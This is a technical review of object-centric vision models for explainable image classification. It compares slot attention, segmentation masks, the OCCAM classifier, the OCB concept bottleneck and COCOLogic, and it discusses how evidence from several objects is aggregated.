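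The researchers rendered scenes in three styles and reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. In CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the easy training set used the other 80%, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. Super-CLEVR, which contains vehicles with labelled parts, needed smaller shares to make the test difficult. They then trained question-answering networks on DINOv2's 256 patches or DINOSAURv2's seven slots. The table shows accuracy on the unseen objects.

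| Training set | Patches, 2 layers (%) | Slots, 2 layers (%) | Patches, 5 layers (%) | Slots, 5 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

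With two layers, the slots did better in all but one of these cases. The largest gain, 12.3 points, was on the medium version of CLEVRTex. With five layers, most of the advantage disappeared. Including the medium sets, the slots did worse in five of nine cases, better in three and the same in one, and their largest gain on a hard set was 0.4 points. Kapl and colleagues describe slots as superior in the harder settings, but for the larger network it would be more accurate to say that slots did no worse and used less computation.

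Slots save substantial computation. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, the network with patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best accuracy and three times as much to exceed it by 3.5 points. Slots also needed fewer training images. On the easy version of MOVi-C, patches outperformed slots only with the five-layer network and all 40,000 images.

Learned slots also did much better than ordinary clusters. On easy CLEVRTex with the two-layer network, slots reached 76.5% accuracy, while the same number of vectors produced by running k-means on DINOv2's patches reached 53.0%. The learned part of slot attention evidently matters more for answering questions than it did for the overlap scores on VOC.

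Kapl and colleagues trained another network on the true properties of every visible object. It scored nearly 100% on unseen CLEVRTex objects after training on the easy set, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the hard one. A network can therefore give a wrong answer even with a correct description of the objects if it was trained on too few combinations. All of these scenes are synthetic, and the researchers leave photographs to future work.

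### Segmenting the image first

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) asks whether researchers still need slots to separate objects. It compares slot models with two segmentation models, Segment Anything (SAM) and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), neither of which had trained on the MOVi scenes used for the test. MOVi-E scenes, with 11 to 23 objects each, are more crowded than MOVi-C scenes.

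| Model | mBO on MOVi-C (%) | mBO on MOVi-E (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

FT-DINOSAUR also adjusts its pretrained encoder during training, and SlotDiffusion has a decoder based on an image generator. The gap is largest in the crowded scenes. Merging slots, a later improvement, hasn't closed it. Chatzisavvas and colleagues reached 48.4% on MOVi-C by adding merging to DINOSAUR. They don't rely on foreground ARI, because it gives higher scores to models that combine several objects. On MOVi-E, merging doubled foreground ARI from 32% to 64%.

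The segmentation models were trained on images with outlined objects, about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM, while the slot models had to discover objects without outlines. This difference matters for a theory of how objects could emerge from unlabelled images, but a user who wants an explanation of a photograph mainly needs the outlines to be accurate.

### How OCCAM classifies an image

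Rubinstein and colleagues then built a classifier called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), which needs no further training. It works in four steps.

1. **Segment.** HQES or a slot model divides the image into masks. OCCAM discards masks that are tiny or broken into many pieces, and those that reach most of the image's corners and edges, since they probably cover the background.
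2. **Mask.** For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the object and enlarges the result.
3. **Encode.** CLIP encodes each crop separately and compares it with phrases such as "A photo of a dog" to get a probability for every class.
4. **Select.** OCCAM chooses the crop that seems most likely to show the main object, and returns the class with the highest probability for that crop.

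For the selection step, five CLIP models classify every crop, and OCCAM chooses the one about which they are most confident on average. It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one class has most of the probability:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

With three classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, so OCCAM would choose the first crop. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a version that chooses the crop with the highest probability for the true label, to show how well the masks and the classifier could work if the choice of object were nearly perfect. This version is unusable in practice because it needs the true label in advance.

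They tested OCCAM on images with misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds contains cut-outs of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. UrbanCars does the same with city and country cars, and adds a second misleading object, such as a cow or a fire hydrant. ImageNet-9 places objects on backgrounds from unrelated classes. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The first two columns of results show accuracy on the group with the lowest score, and the other two show ordinary accuracy. Every row uses the same CLIP model for classification.

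| Masks and choice of crop | Waterbirds (%) | UrbanCars (%) | ImageNet-9 (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no masks | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, most confident | 83.8 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES, most confident | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, true label | 92.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES, true label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

Rubinstein and colleagues emphasise results from the last two rows. The usable version of OCCAM helped greatly on ImageNet-D and moderately on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds, it gained only 3.2 points with HQES and almost nothing with FT-DINOSAUR. On ImageNet-9, it did worse with either than using the unmasked image.

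### Choosing the right object

Using the true label to choose a crop can make a poor classifier look good, so those results need some caution. With two classes, OCCAM's answer is right whenever at least one crop leads to the right label. A classifier that guessed at random on each of five crops would get at least one right 97% of the time. UrbanCars has only two classes, so OCCAM's score of 100% on it is hard to interpret.

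Rubinstein and colleagues could check for this problem on Waterbirds because the data set includes the true outlines of the birds. Classifying the birds from those outlines gave 96.7% accuracy, close to the 96.0% from choosing by the true label. In a random sample of 100 images, the crop chosen with the true label showed something other than the bird in only five. The potential gain on Waterbirds is therefore real. A system that could identify the bird's mask would gain about 13 points over the unmasked image, though the usable version achieved only a quarter of that.

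Confidence can mislead because a background may look like strong evidence for a class. CLIP could assign higher confidence to "water bird" for a crop of a lake than to "land bird" for a crop of a dark, half-hidden bird. When OCCAM chose masks by the confidence of a single CLIP model, its accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 78.6%, below the score with no masks.

The usual test of selection methods did not reveal this difference of more than nine points on Waterbirds. Using ordinary ImageNet photographs, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often each method ranks a crop of the main object above a crop of something else. The five models' entropy did so 89.6% of the time, and the true label 90.1%.

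This weakness also affects explanations. OCCAM could explain its answer by showing the crop it chose, and the final label does depend on the pixels in that crop. But if the crop shows the lake, this is a faithful explanation of a bad decision. It also omits the comparison that led OCCAM to choose that crop over the others. A fuller explanation would list every crop with its confidence, so that a user could see that OCCAM had a crop of the bird but gave the lake crop higher confidence.

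### Cropped objects and context

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole image, including the background, along with a mask showing where to focus. With HQES masks and the true label, it scored 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 96.0% for the grey crops. The two methods start from slightly different CLIP models, but the result suggests that some of the background still influences AlphaCLIP's answer. A mask that marks the bird perfectly could therefore be an incomplete explanation of that answer.

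Grey crops can also help explain a model's mistakes. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP scored 15.0 points lower on the uncommon settings. If the background were the only cause, removing it from both sets would close the gap. With HQES crops and the true label, a gap of 8.5 points remained. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in uncommon settings are also harder for other reasons. A heatmap that highlighted the dirt would not have revealed that there were other reasons.

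But removing the context also removes information needed to answer some questions, including each object's size and position. OCCAM's tests only require naming one main object, not counting objects or identifying relations between them.

### Why some researchers still work on slots

Researchers who study slots mostly accept that object discovery is a poor test of what slots are for. Singh and colleagues, for example, test slots inside vision-language models instead. They keep the original aim of learning objects without labels. Rubinstein and colleagues had already argued that researchers should drop this restriction and use all available data. They noted that infants, who often inspire this work, learn from motion and depth as well as still images. Learning without labels would still be useful for images very different from those a segmentation model has seen.

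OCCAM also tests only part of what a slot model does. It uses FT-DINOSAUR to produce masks, then discards the slot vectors and encodes the crops with CLIP. The comparison shows that HQES produces better masks for this purpose, but it doesn't test whether the slot vectors would be better for answering questions. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues did test the vectors and found that seven slots could match 256 patches on photographs, but none of the 15 representations they tested were separately encoded segments. A fair test for visual reasoning would give slot vectors and separately encoded segments, with their positions, to the same network and test it on questions about counts, attributes and relations.

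Slots are also used outside question answering. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) uses them in a model that predicts how a scene will change, which requires a compact description that the model can update over time. The paper describes its slots as components that aren't guaranteed to match physical objects. That may be good enough for prediction, but an explanation that called one of these components "the ball" would need separate evidence that it matches the ball.

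For explaining answers about photographs, segmentation models are currently better than slots at showing where the objects are. Slots are better when the next network must be small, although their vectors may contain context from elsewhere in the image or lose properties such as colour. The two can be combined, for example by using a segmentation model's masks to group the patch features. This would improve the outlines, but the features inside them would still contain context from elsewhere in the image.

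### When a slot stands for a concept

Some classifiers designed to explain their decisions on photographs also use slot attention, but their slots don't stand for objects. In the original method, any slot can hold any object, but these classifiers give each slot a fixed meaning across all images.

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives each class its own slot. The slot for a bird species collects evidence for that species from anywhere in the image, and its attention map shows where the evidence is. The model computes the class's score from this evidence. Another version collects evidence against a class, to show why a photograph is not of a particular species. Because the slots represent classes rather than individual objects, two birds of the same species share one slot.

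BotCL, from *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), assigns each slot a visual pattern that recurs in the training images. It learns these patterns without concept labels, scores how strongly each one is present, and predicts the class from the scores with a linear layer. This makes it a concept bottleneck model, and it also produces a heatmap for every concept. A person has to look at examples to decide what each pattern means, as with the codes from *Neural Concept Binder*.

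In *Concept-Centric Transformers*, Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023) use a slot-based memory to extract semantic concepts and cross-attention to relate them to the image. They tested the model on CIFAR100, ImageNet and the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck. It was more accurate than every other concept-based method in the comparison, and its explanations were more consistent. Consistency helps readers who want a concept to mean the same thing in every image, but consistent explanations can still be wrong.

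These designs suit tasks such as identifying a bird from its beak or wing pattern, where the photograph usually shows one bird. They are less suited to questions about several objects. In the photograph of a dog in a red coat beside a blue ball, a slot for "red" would cover the coat and one for "ball" would cover the ball. A person looking at BotCL's two maps could see that the ball isn't red, but the linear layer receives only the two scores.

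## How does a model turn detected objects into an explanation?

To explain its answer in terms of objects, a model has to describe each object in terms people understand and compute the answer from those descriptions. A separate segmentation model can accurately outline a dog and a ball, but its masks don't explain why the first model answered yes to a question about the image. Researchers first met this requirement on synthetic scenes, where a few properties describe every object.

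### Running a program on a table of objects

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers questions about CLEVR scenes using a table of the objects in them. The detector Mask R-CNN finds the objects and labels each one's shape, size, colour and material. The system drops any detection with a score below 0.9, and a second network estimates the positions of the remaining objects.

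Another network translates the question into a program, a sequence of simple operations on the table. For "Is there a red ball next to a dog?", the program could start with the whole table, keep the dogs, find the objects next to them, keep the red ones, keep the balls, and check whether anything is left. Each operation is an ordinary Python function, so a person can see which rows remain after every step.

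Yi and colleagues' system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. It learned from 4,000 labelled scenes, 270 questions with annotated programs, and a larger set of questions with only the answers. Yi and colleagues also checked whether the programs were right. An earlier model trained with 9,000 annotated programs recovered only about half of the correct programs, and it sometimes reached the right answer through a long, wrong program. In that model, learned networks carried out the operations, so the name of an operation didn't guarantee what it did.

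This design meets two of the three conditions for a faithful explanation. The answer depends on the image only through the table, and a person can follow every step from the table to the answer. (If a program is invalid, the system raises an error and picks an answer at random.) But the table's columns must be fixed in advance, which is practical for CLEVR but not for most photographs.

### Choosing the boxes

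*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* introduced OCB, a concept bottleneck model for photographs. It uses a vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases instead of the fixed columns, and a linear layer instead of the program. Only the linear layer needs training, because the rest of OCB is pretrained.

OCB starts with an object-proposal model, either Mask R-CNN or Segment Anything (SAM), which returns boxes with certainty scores. It ignores Mask R-CNN's labels and keeps only the boxes and scores. It then filters the boxes in four steps, with these thresholds for Mask R-CNN:

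1. Drop boxes that cover less than 1% or more than 85% of the image.
2. Drop boxes with a certainty below 0.2.
3. Go through the rest from most to least certain, and drop any box whose overlap with one already kept is above 0.5. Overlap is again the shared area divided by the combined area.
4. Keep the first k boxes.

For SAM, the minimum size is 2% and the minimum certainty is 0.94, where certainty measures how stable the mask is.

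Suppose the photograph shows the brown dog on the lawn with a red ball at its paws and a blue ball farther away. With k = 3, the filter might work as follows:

| Proposed box | Share of image | Certainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20% | 0.98 | Kept |
| Red ball | 2% | 0.90 | Kept |
| Blue ball | 0.6% | 0.85 | Dropped: too small |
| Dog's front half | 12% | 0.60 | Dropped: overlap with dog is 0.6 |
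| Dog's head | 5% | 0.45 | Kept: overlap with dog is 0.25 |
| Patch of shade | 4% | 0.10 | Dropped: too uncertain |

The dog now has two boxes because a small box inside a large one has a low overlap score with it, so both passed the filter. In a real photograph, several boxes for the same airplane also passed the filter. The blue ball has no box, so an explanation based on these boxes could not include it, even as an irrelevant object.

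Lowering the minimum size brings back small objects. On COCOLogic, a test described below, accuracy was 69.3% with a minimum of 0.5%, 67.7% with a minimum of 5%, and lower than both with a minimum of 2%. On photographs of scenes, a higher minimum worked slightly better.

### Describing each box in words

OCB crops the image to each box, resizes the crop and encodes it with CLIP. It then translates the resulting embedding into words using SpLiCE, a method introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024). Because CLIP can embed words as well as images, SpLiCE can find a short list of words whose embeddings add up to roughly the embedding of the image.

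The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after some filtering. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word. It then rescales every vector to length one and finds the weights w that minimise

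‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ,  with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here z is the image's vector, C has one column cⱼ for each word, and wⱼ is the weight of word j. The first term measures how far the mixture is from the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

If all the word vectors were at right angles to one another, the solution would be simple:

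wⱼ = max(0, cⱼ · z − λ)

OCB uses λ = 0.25. If word vectors did not overlap, similarities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.5 for "ball", 0.3 for "grass" and 0.2 for "cat" would give weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. In practice, vectors for related words such as "dog" and "puppy" account for much of the same embedding, so a large weight for one leaves less for the other to account for. A weight of zero for "dog" is therefore weak evidence that the crop contains no dog.

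Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's embeddings add up as SpLiCE assumes. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and found that the embedding of the combined picture was roughly the average of the two images' embeddings, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 (1 would mean the same direction). This supports the use of sums, but a sum of words for the whole image doesn't show which words describe the same object (the binding problem). OCB reduces this problem by cropping the image first.

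The words reproduce CLIP's embedding only loosely. By cosine similarity, they often did no better than a vocabulary of random vectors, although they kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy. This would be a serious gap in an explanation of CLIP itself, but it matters less for OCB because its final layer receives the word scores, not the embedding.

It matters more whether each score carries the information its name suggests. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces by setting the scores for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The information about glasses was evidently concentrated in those two scores, at least in these portraits. The results for OCB show that small crops are a harder case.

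### From words to an answer

OCB makes one list of word scores for each box and another for the whole image. It combines the lists into a single vector, for example by adding them, and the linear layer computes class scores from that vector. A user can inspect both the words found in each box and the weights that turn words into a prediction.

In a photograph of a dinner, the whole-image list began with "dinner", "broccoli", "plated", "seafood" and "vegetarian". The boxes added things it had missed:

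| Box | Top words |
|---|---|
| 1 | wine, label, martini, patent, champagne |
| 2 | plated, dinner, fork, cutlery, rhinestone |
| 3 | kale, dinner, recipe, broccoli, asparagus |

A person can work out that the first box contains a wine glass and the second a fork, but the words "patent" and "rhinestone" are probably noise. For another photograph, "pelican" appeared in the list for the whole image and in the lists for two boxes, which showed that there were two pelicans.

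These examples show what OCB found in each box, but not why it predicted a class. "Wine" might have had a large weight for the predicted class or none at all. OCB could report each word's contribution because the weights are available, but the published examples don't include those contributions.

### COCOLogic

Many image classification tests need only one object, which gives an object-based model little room to show an advantage. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* therefore introduced COCOLogic, which sorts COCO photographs into ten classes according to logical rules about the objects in them. Four of the classes are:

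| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and at least one person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of the kinds cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

COCOLogic includes only photographs that satisfy exactly one of its ten rules. This gives every photograph a single label, but it also changes what the rules mean in practice. "Leash vs Licence" requires a dog or a car but not both, and "Odd Ride Out" requires exactly one kind of vehicle from bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus. A photograph with a car, no dog and no other vehicle satisfies both rules, so COCOLogic excludes it. Every "Leash vs Licence" photograph with a car must therefore also contain another kind of vehicle, and a model could learn to look for the other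 vehicle instead.

The classes are also very uneven in size, so the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the ten classes. This gives the 24 images of "Animal Meets Traffic" as much influence as the 8,252 of "Occupied Interior". Even if all 24 were test images, classifying one of them differently would change the score by 0.4 points. The reported variation between training runs is only about 0.1 points for OCB, but these runs use the same test images, so it doesn't capture the uncertainty from having so few in this class.

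### How much did the objects help?

The table compares OCB with two models that use SpLiCE on the whole image only. The second has a weaker penalty, so that it produces about as many non-zero word scores as OCB. The opaque model is a small neural network that predicts the class directly from CLIP's embedding of the whole image. SUN397 contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene. For VOC and COCO, the task is to identify every kind of object in the photograph. The score for these two is mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that contain a kind of object above those that don't.

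| Model | VOC (%) | COCO (%) | SUN397 (%) | COCOLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image words | 82.4 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Whole-image words, weaker penalty | 82.9 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| Opaque model | 89.6 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 66.0 |

OCB did better than both whole-image models on all four tests, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more words. The gain was largest on COCOLogic and only about half a point on SUN397. This fits the argument that objects help most when a question depends on several of them and least when it concerns the whole scene.

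But the size of the gain on COCOLogic depends heavily on the detector. Compared with the whole-image model with the weaker penalty, OCB gained 8.8 points with Mask R-CNN and 2.4 with SAM. Mask R-CNN had learned to detect the same COCO categories that COCOLogic's rules use. Although OCB discards the labels, a box from Mask R-CNN still indicates that the region probably contains an object from one of these categories. SAM also returns parts and other regions irrelevant to the rules. The gain with SAM is therefore a better guide to what OCB would add on a task without a matching detector.

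Some of the gain may also come from looking at parts of the image in detail, whether or not they are objects. An earlier concept bottleneck model that uses patches as well as the whole image scored 65.8% on COCOLogic, compared with 68.6% for a version of OCB with the same vocabulary and no sparsity penalty. The same comparison lists 89.6% for OCB on SUN397, 14 points above its main result on that dataset. This may be a copying error, because 89.6% is also the opaque model's score on VOC.

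### Near misses

The four researchers who built OCB later made a harder test, *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026). They note that the first version contains shortcuts, such as a bowl being enough to predict the class "Breakfast Guests". The new version lets a photograph satisfy several rules at once, and it labels near misses, which are photographs that narrowly fail a rule. For the rule "exactly two of the kinds bottle, cup and pizza", a photograph with only a cup is a near miss, and so is one with all three.

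The table shows balanced accuracy on all images and ordinary accuracy on the near misses, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Source of concepts | Final step | All images (%) | Near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Linear layer | 94.0 | 44.1 |
| True object labels | Small network | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Mask R-CNN's labels | Linear layer | 88.8 | 42.0 |
| Mask R-CNN's labels | Small network | 92.1 | 48.5 |
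| OCB | Linear layer | 85.8 | 31.2 |
| OCB | Small network | 86.2 | 31.3 |
| CLIP on the whole image | Linear layer | 84.7 | 28.1 |
| CLIP on the whole image | Small network | 86.5 | 27.1 |

OCB wrongly accepted more than two thirds of the near misses. Overall, it scored about one point higher than whole-image CLIP with a linear layer and slightly lower with a small network. The two versions of the test differ in several ways. In particular, both models now used only COCO's category names as their vocabulary, which may have helped the whole-image model.

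The first row shows that the linear layer is part of the problem. In the rule about bottles, cups and pizzas, adding a cup to a bottle should change the answer from no to yes, while adding a cup to a bottle and a pizza should change it from yes to no. In a linear layer, adding a cup always changes the score by the same amount in the same direction, so no choice of weights can do both. OCB's explanation for a photograph with all three could list the right objects and report their contributions correctly even when the answer is wrong. A small network can learn such rules, but it is much harder to interpret.

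Using Mask R-CNN's labels directly also worked better than OCB, with either final step. If a detector can label every relevant kind of object, a table of its labels is simpler and more accurate than a list of words from CLIP. OCB is more useful when the answer depends on objects or properties that the detector doesn't label.

### How far can a user trust the explanation?

OCB can use its whole-image scores to reach an answer without the boxes. These scores matter a great deal on VOC, where performance was 82.4% with them alone, 77.5% with only the object scores, and 85.8% with both. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports this comparison only for VOC, so it isn't clear how much OCB's answers on COCOLogic depend on the whole image.

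OCB's crops also keep the background that OCCAM paints grey, and small crops become blurry when enlarged for CLIP. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a square box that covers 1% of the image is about 55 pixels wide, while CLIP usually expects 224. The OCB researchers found that small crops sometimes give noisy words. Some crops may not contain a recognisable object at all, since the filter accepts certainties as low as 0.2, compared with 0.9 in Yi and colleagues' system.

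A correctly detected object can also be a confounder. Most of the SUN397 photographs labelled "snow field" contain people, and Mask R-CNN finds them, so OCB can learn to treat people as evidence for a snow field. Someone who looked at the weights in the explanation would at least be able to see this.

OCB's explanations may be too long to understand easily. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. SpLiCE typically returns 5 to 20 words per image, so three boxes and the whole image would give 20 to 80 entries, some of them repeated. In Bhalla and colleagues' user study, people preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of other concept bottleneck models, but SpLiCE's explanations didn't divide the image into objects. The evidence for OCB's explanations comes from inspecting a few photographs. Its developers did not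 run a user study, or remove or alter objects to test whether the explanations were faithful.

### Readable rules instead of weights

Some newer systems return to programs, which can express "exactly two" and "no person". In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model lists the objects in each training image with their properties, such as "candles, colourful". A search procedure then looks for a short program that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. In one case it found a program that returns yes if any object in the image is round.

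The rule is easy to read and correct. On CLEVR-Hans3, the researchers noticed that some programs relied on the colours red and gold, which were unrelated to the true rules. Removing those two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3 points. On small tasks made from COCOLogic, with 20 training images each, the programs improved accuracy for three of the five vision-language models and reduced it for the other two.

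These programs make the last step transparent, but the lists they start from are harder to check. The vision-language model writes each list after processing the whole image, without marking which region each entry refers to. Wüst and colleagues describe the lack of explicit object representations as a limitation, especially for spatial relations. Mistakes in the lists also reduce accuracy. In a version of COCOLogic-V2 with only 24 training images per rule, Steinmann and colleagues got 72.3% accuracy from programs based on a vision-language model's lists and 89.2% from programs based on the true objects. OCB scored 52.4% with so few examples, barely better than guessing.

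In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) keep the objects separate by combining slots with a logic program, much like the model they trained on CLEVR with few labels. They again tested on synthetic scenes and skin lesions rather than everyday photographs.

### Asking for objects by name

Mask R-CNN can find only the kinds of object it has learned, and SAM finds regions without naming them. Text-prompted segmentation could avoid both limits. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a Meta model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "red ball", and returns a mask for every match. It doesn't support longer descriptions that identify an object by its relation to another, so a system would still have to work out which ball is next to the dog.

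*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses text prompts in a concept bottleneck model. A detection and segmentation pipeline takes a list of candidate concepts and finds regions that match them. Like OCB, the method discards regions that are too small or too large, but it merges those that overlap heavily instead of dropping one. It then scores the concepts in each region and learns how much weight to give each region in the prediction. Masks follow an object's shape more closely than OCB's boxes, so less of the lawn should end up in the ball's description.

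An explanation can outline an object precisely but misname it, because a segmentation model can produce an accurate mask for the wrong phrase. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested SAM 3 and similar systems on 2,146 edited images in which an object kept its outline but had a different surface, material or surroundings. Each image came with a correct phrase and a misleading one. The models often produced accurate masks for the misleading phrase too, apparently because they responded to a striking feature rather than to what the object was.

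The model can also miss objects that are present. SAM 3 computes a separate score for whether the requested thing is in the image, and *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that this score can suppress things that another part of the model has located, such as camouflaged animals. If a rule requires "a chair and no person", a suppressed detection of a person could make the answer wrong, and the list of objects would not show that anything had been suppressed.

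## How can evidence from many objects be combined without losing track of them?

OCB, the concept bottleneck model for photographs, makes one list of word scores for each detected box and another for the whole image. Its final linear layer takes an input of fixed length, but the number of boxes varies between photographs, so the lists have to be combined into a single input. This step is called aggregation. The aggregation rule affects both what the model can learn and traceability, the ability to follow a contribution to the answer back to one object.

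### Five rules

Suppose the vocabulary has C words and the designer allows at most k boxes. If a photograph has fewer boxes, OCB fills the missing lists with zeros. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* compares five rules for combining the k + 1 lists:

| Rule | What it passes on | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | All the lists, placed end to end | (k + 1)C |
| Sum | The total score for each word | C |
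| Max | The highest score for each word | C |
| Count | The number of lists in which each word has a non-zero score | C |
| Sum with count | The totals followed by the counts | 2C |

With a vocabulary of three words, each image or box gets three scores, in the order dog, red, ball. For a photograph of a brown dog with a red ball, the whole image gets (0.3, 0.1, 0), the dog's box gets (0.6, 0, 0) and the ball's box gets (0, 0.5, 0.4). For a second photograph, of a red dog with a ball of no particular colour, the 0.5 for "red" moves to the dog's box.

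| Rule | Red ball | Red dog |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Max | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Count | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Concatenation | (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) |

Sum, max and count give the same result for both photographs, so an explanation based on that result can't show which object was red. OCB separated the objects to solve the binding problem, but these rules reintroduce it just before the model answers.

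The counts are also misleading as counts of objects. There is one dog, but "dog" has a count of 2 because the whole-image list also contains the word. If the detector returned another box for the dog's head, the count would be 3. The ball has a count of 1 only because the whole-image list missed it. A very weak score adds as much to a count as a strong one.

### What can still be traced?

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* says that every rule except concatenation can lose the link between a word and its object. This is true of the combined vector. But if the program stores the separate lists, it can recover more than this suggests, because a linear layer applied to a sum is itself a sum over objects:

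w · (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) = w · c₀ + w · c₁ + … + w · c_k

Here c₀ is the whole image's list, c₁ to c_k are the boxes' lists, and w holds the weights for one class. With weights of 2 for dog, 1 for red and 1.5 for ball, the first photograph scores 3.0, of which 0.7 comes from the whole image, 1.2 from the dog and 1.1 from the ball. In the second photograph, the dog contributes 1.7 and the ball 0.6, and the total is still 3.0. The "red" in the second photograph could correctly be traced to the dog, but the model can't give the two photographs different answers, so it can't answer a question that depends on which object is red.

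With max, the score is harder to divide up. The "dog" value comes from the dog's box, so the box seems to contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But deleting the box would lower the score by only 0.6, because the whole image's 0.3 would become the maximum. Crediting the box with 1.2 would identify the right box but overstate how much the answer depended on it.

Concatenation keeps every number in its own place, but it needs many more weights. With 15,000 words and seven boxes, the linear layer receives 120,000 numbers instead of 15,000. For ten classes, the layer needs 1.2 million weights instead of 150,000, all learned from the same images.

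The order of the boxes also has little meaning. OCB sorts them by the detector's confidence, so the dog comes first in one photograph and second in another where it is partly hidden. The layer has separate weights for "red" in the first box and "red" in the second, and it has to learn from separate examples that the difference doesn't matter. Two photographs with the same objects can get different scores because the detector's confidence put the objects in a different order.

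Concatenation doesn't fully solve the binding problem either. It preserves the information about which object was red, but a linear layer can't always combine that information in the way a question requires. Suppose there are two boxes, each with a score of 0 or 1 for "red" and for "ball", and the question is whether any single box is both. In two cases the answer is yes: both words score 1 in box 1 and 0 in box 2, or the reverse. In two other cases the answer is no: "red" scores 1 only in box 1 and "ball" only in box 2, or the reverse. Each pair of cases uses all four of the layer's weights once, so the two yes outputs have the same total as the two no outputs. No threshold can therefore separate them, because two outputs above it would have a larger total than two at or below it.

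### What happened when OCB used each rule?

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports results for all five rules using up to seven boxes from Mask R-CNN. The scores for VOC and COCO are mean average precision, and the others are accuracy.

| Rule | VOC (%) | COCO (%) | SUN397 (%) | COCOLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 82.6 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Max | 83.3 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
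| Sum | 83.0 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 65.4 |
| Count | 85.6 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| Sum with count | 85.7 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 60.2 |

No rule was best on every dataset. Sum with count beat sum by more than two points on VOC but trailed it by more than five on COCOLogic. The OCB researchers attribute the low scores on COCOLogic and SUN397 to overfitting, which they think the coarser numbers encourage. On SUN397, every rule scored below the 74.8% that whole-image words achieve without boxes, so seven boxes were too many for photographs of scenes.

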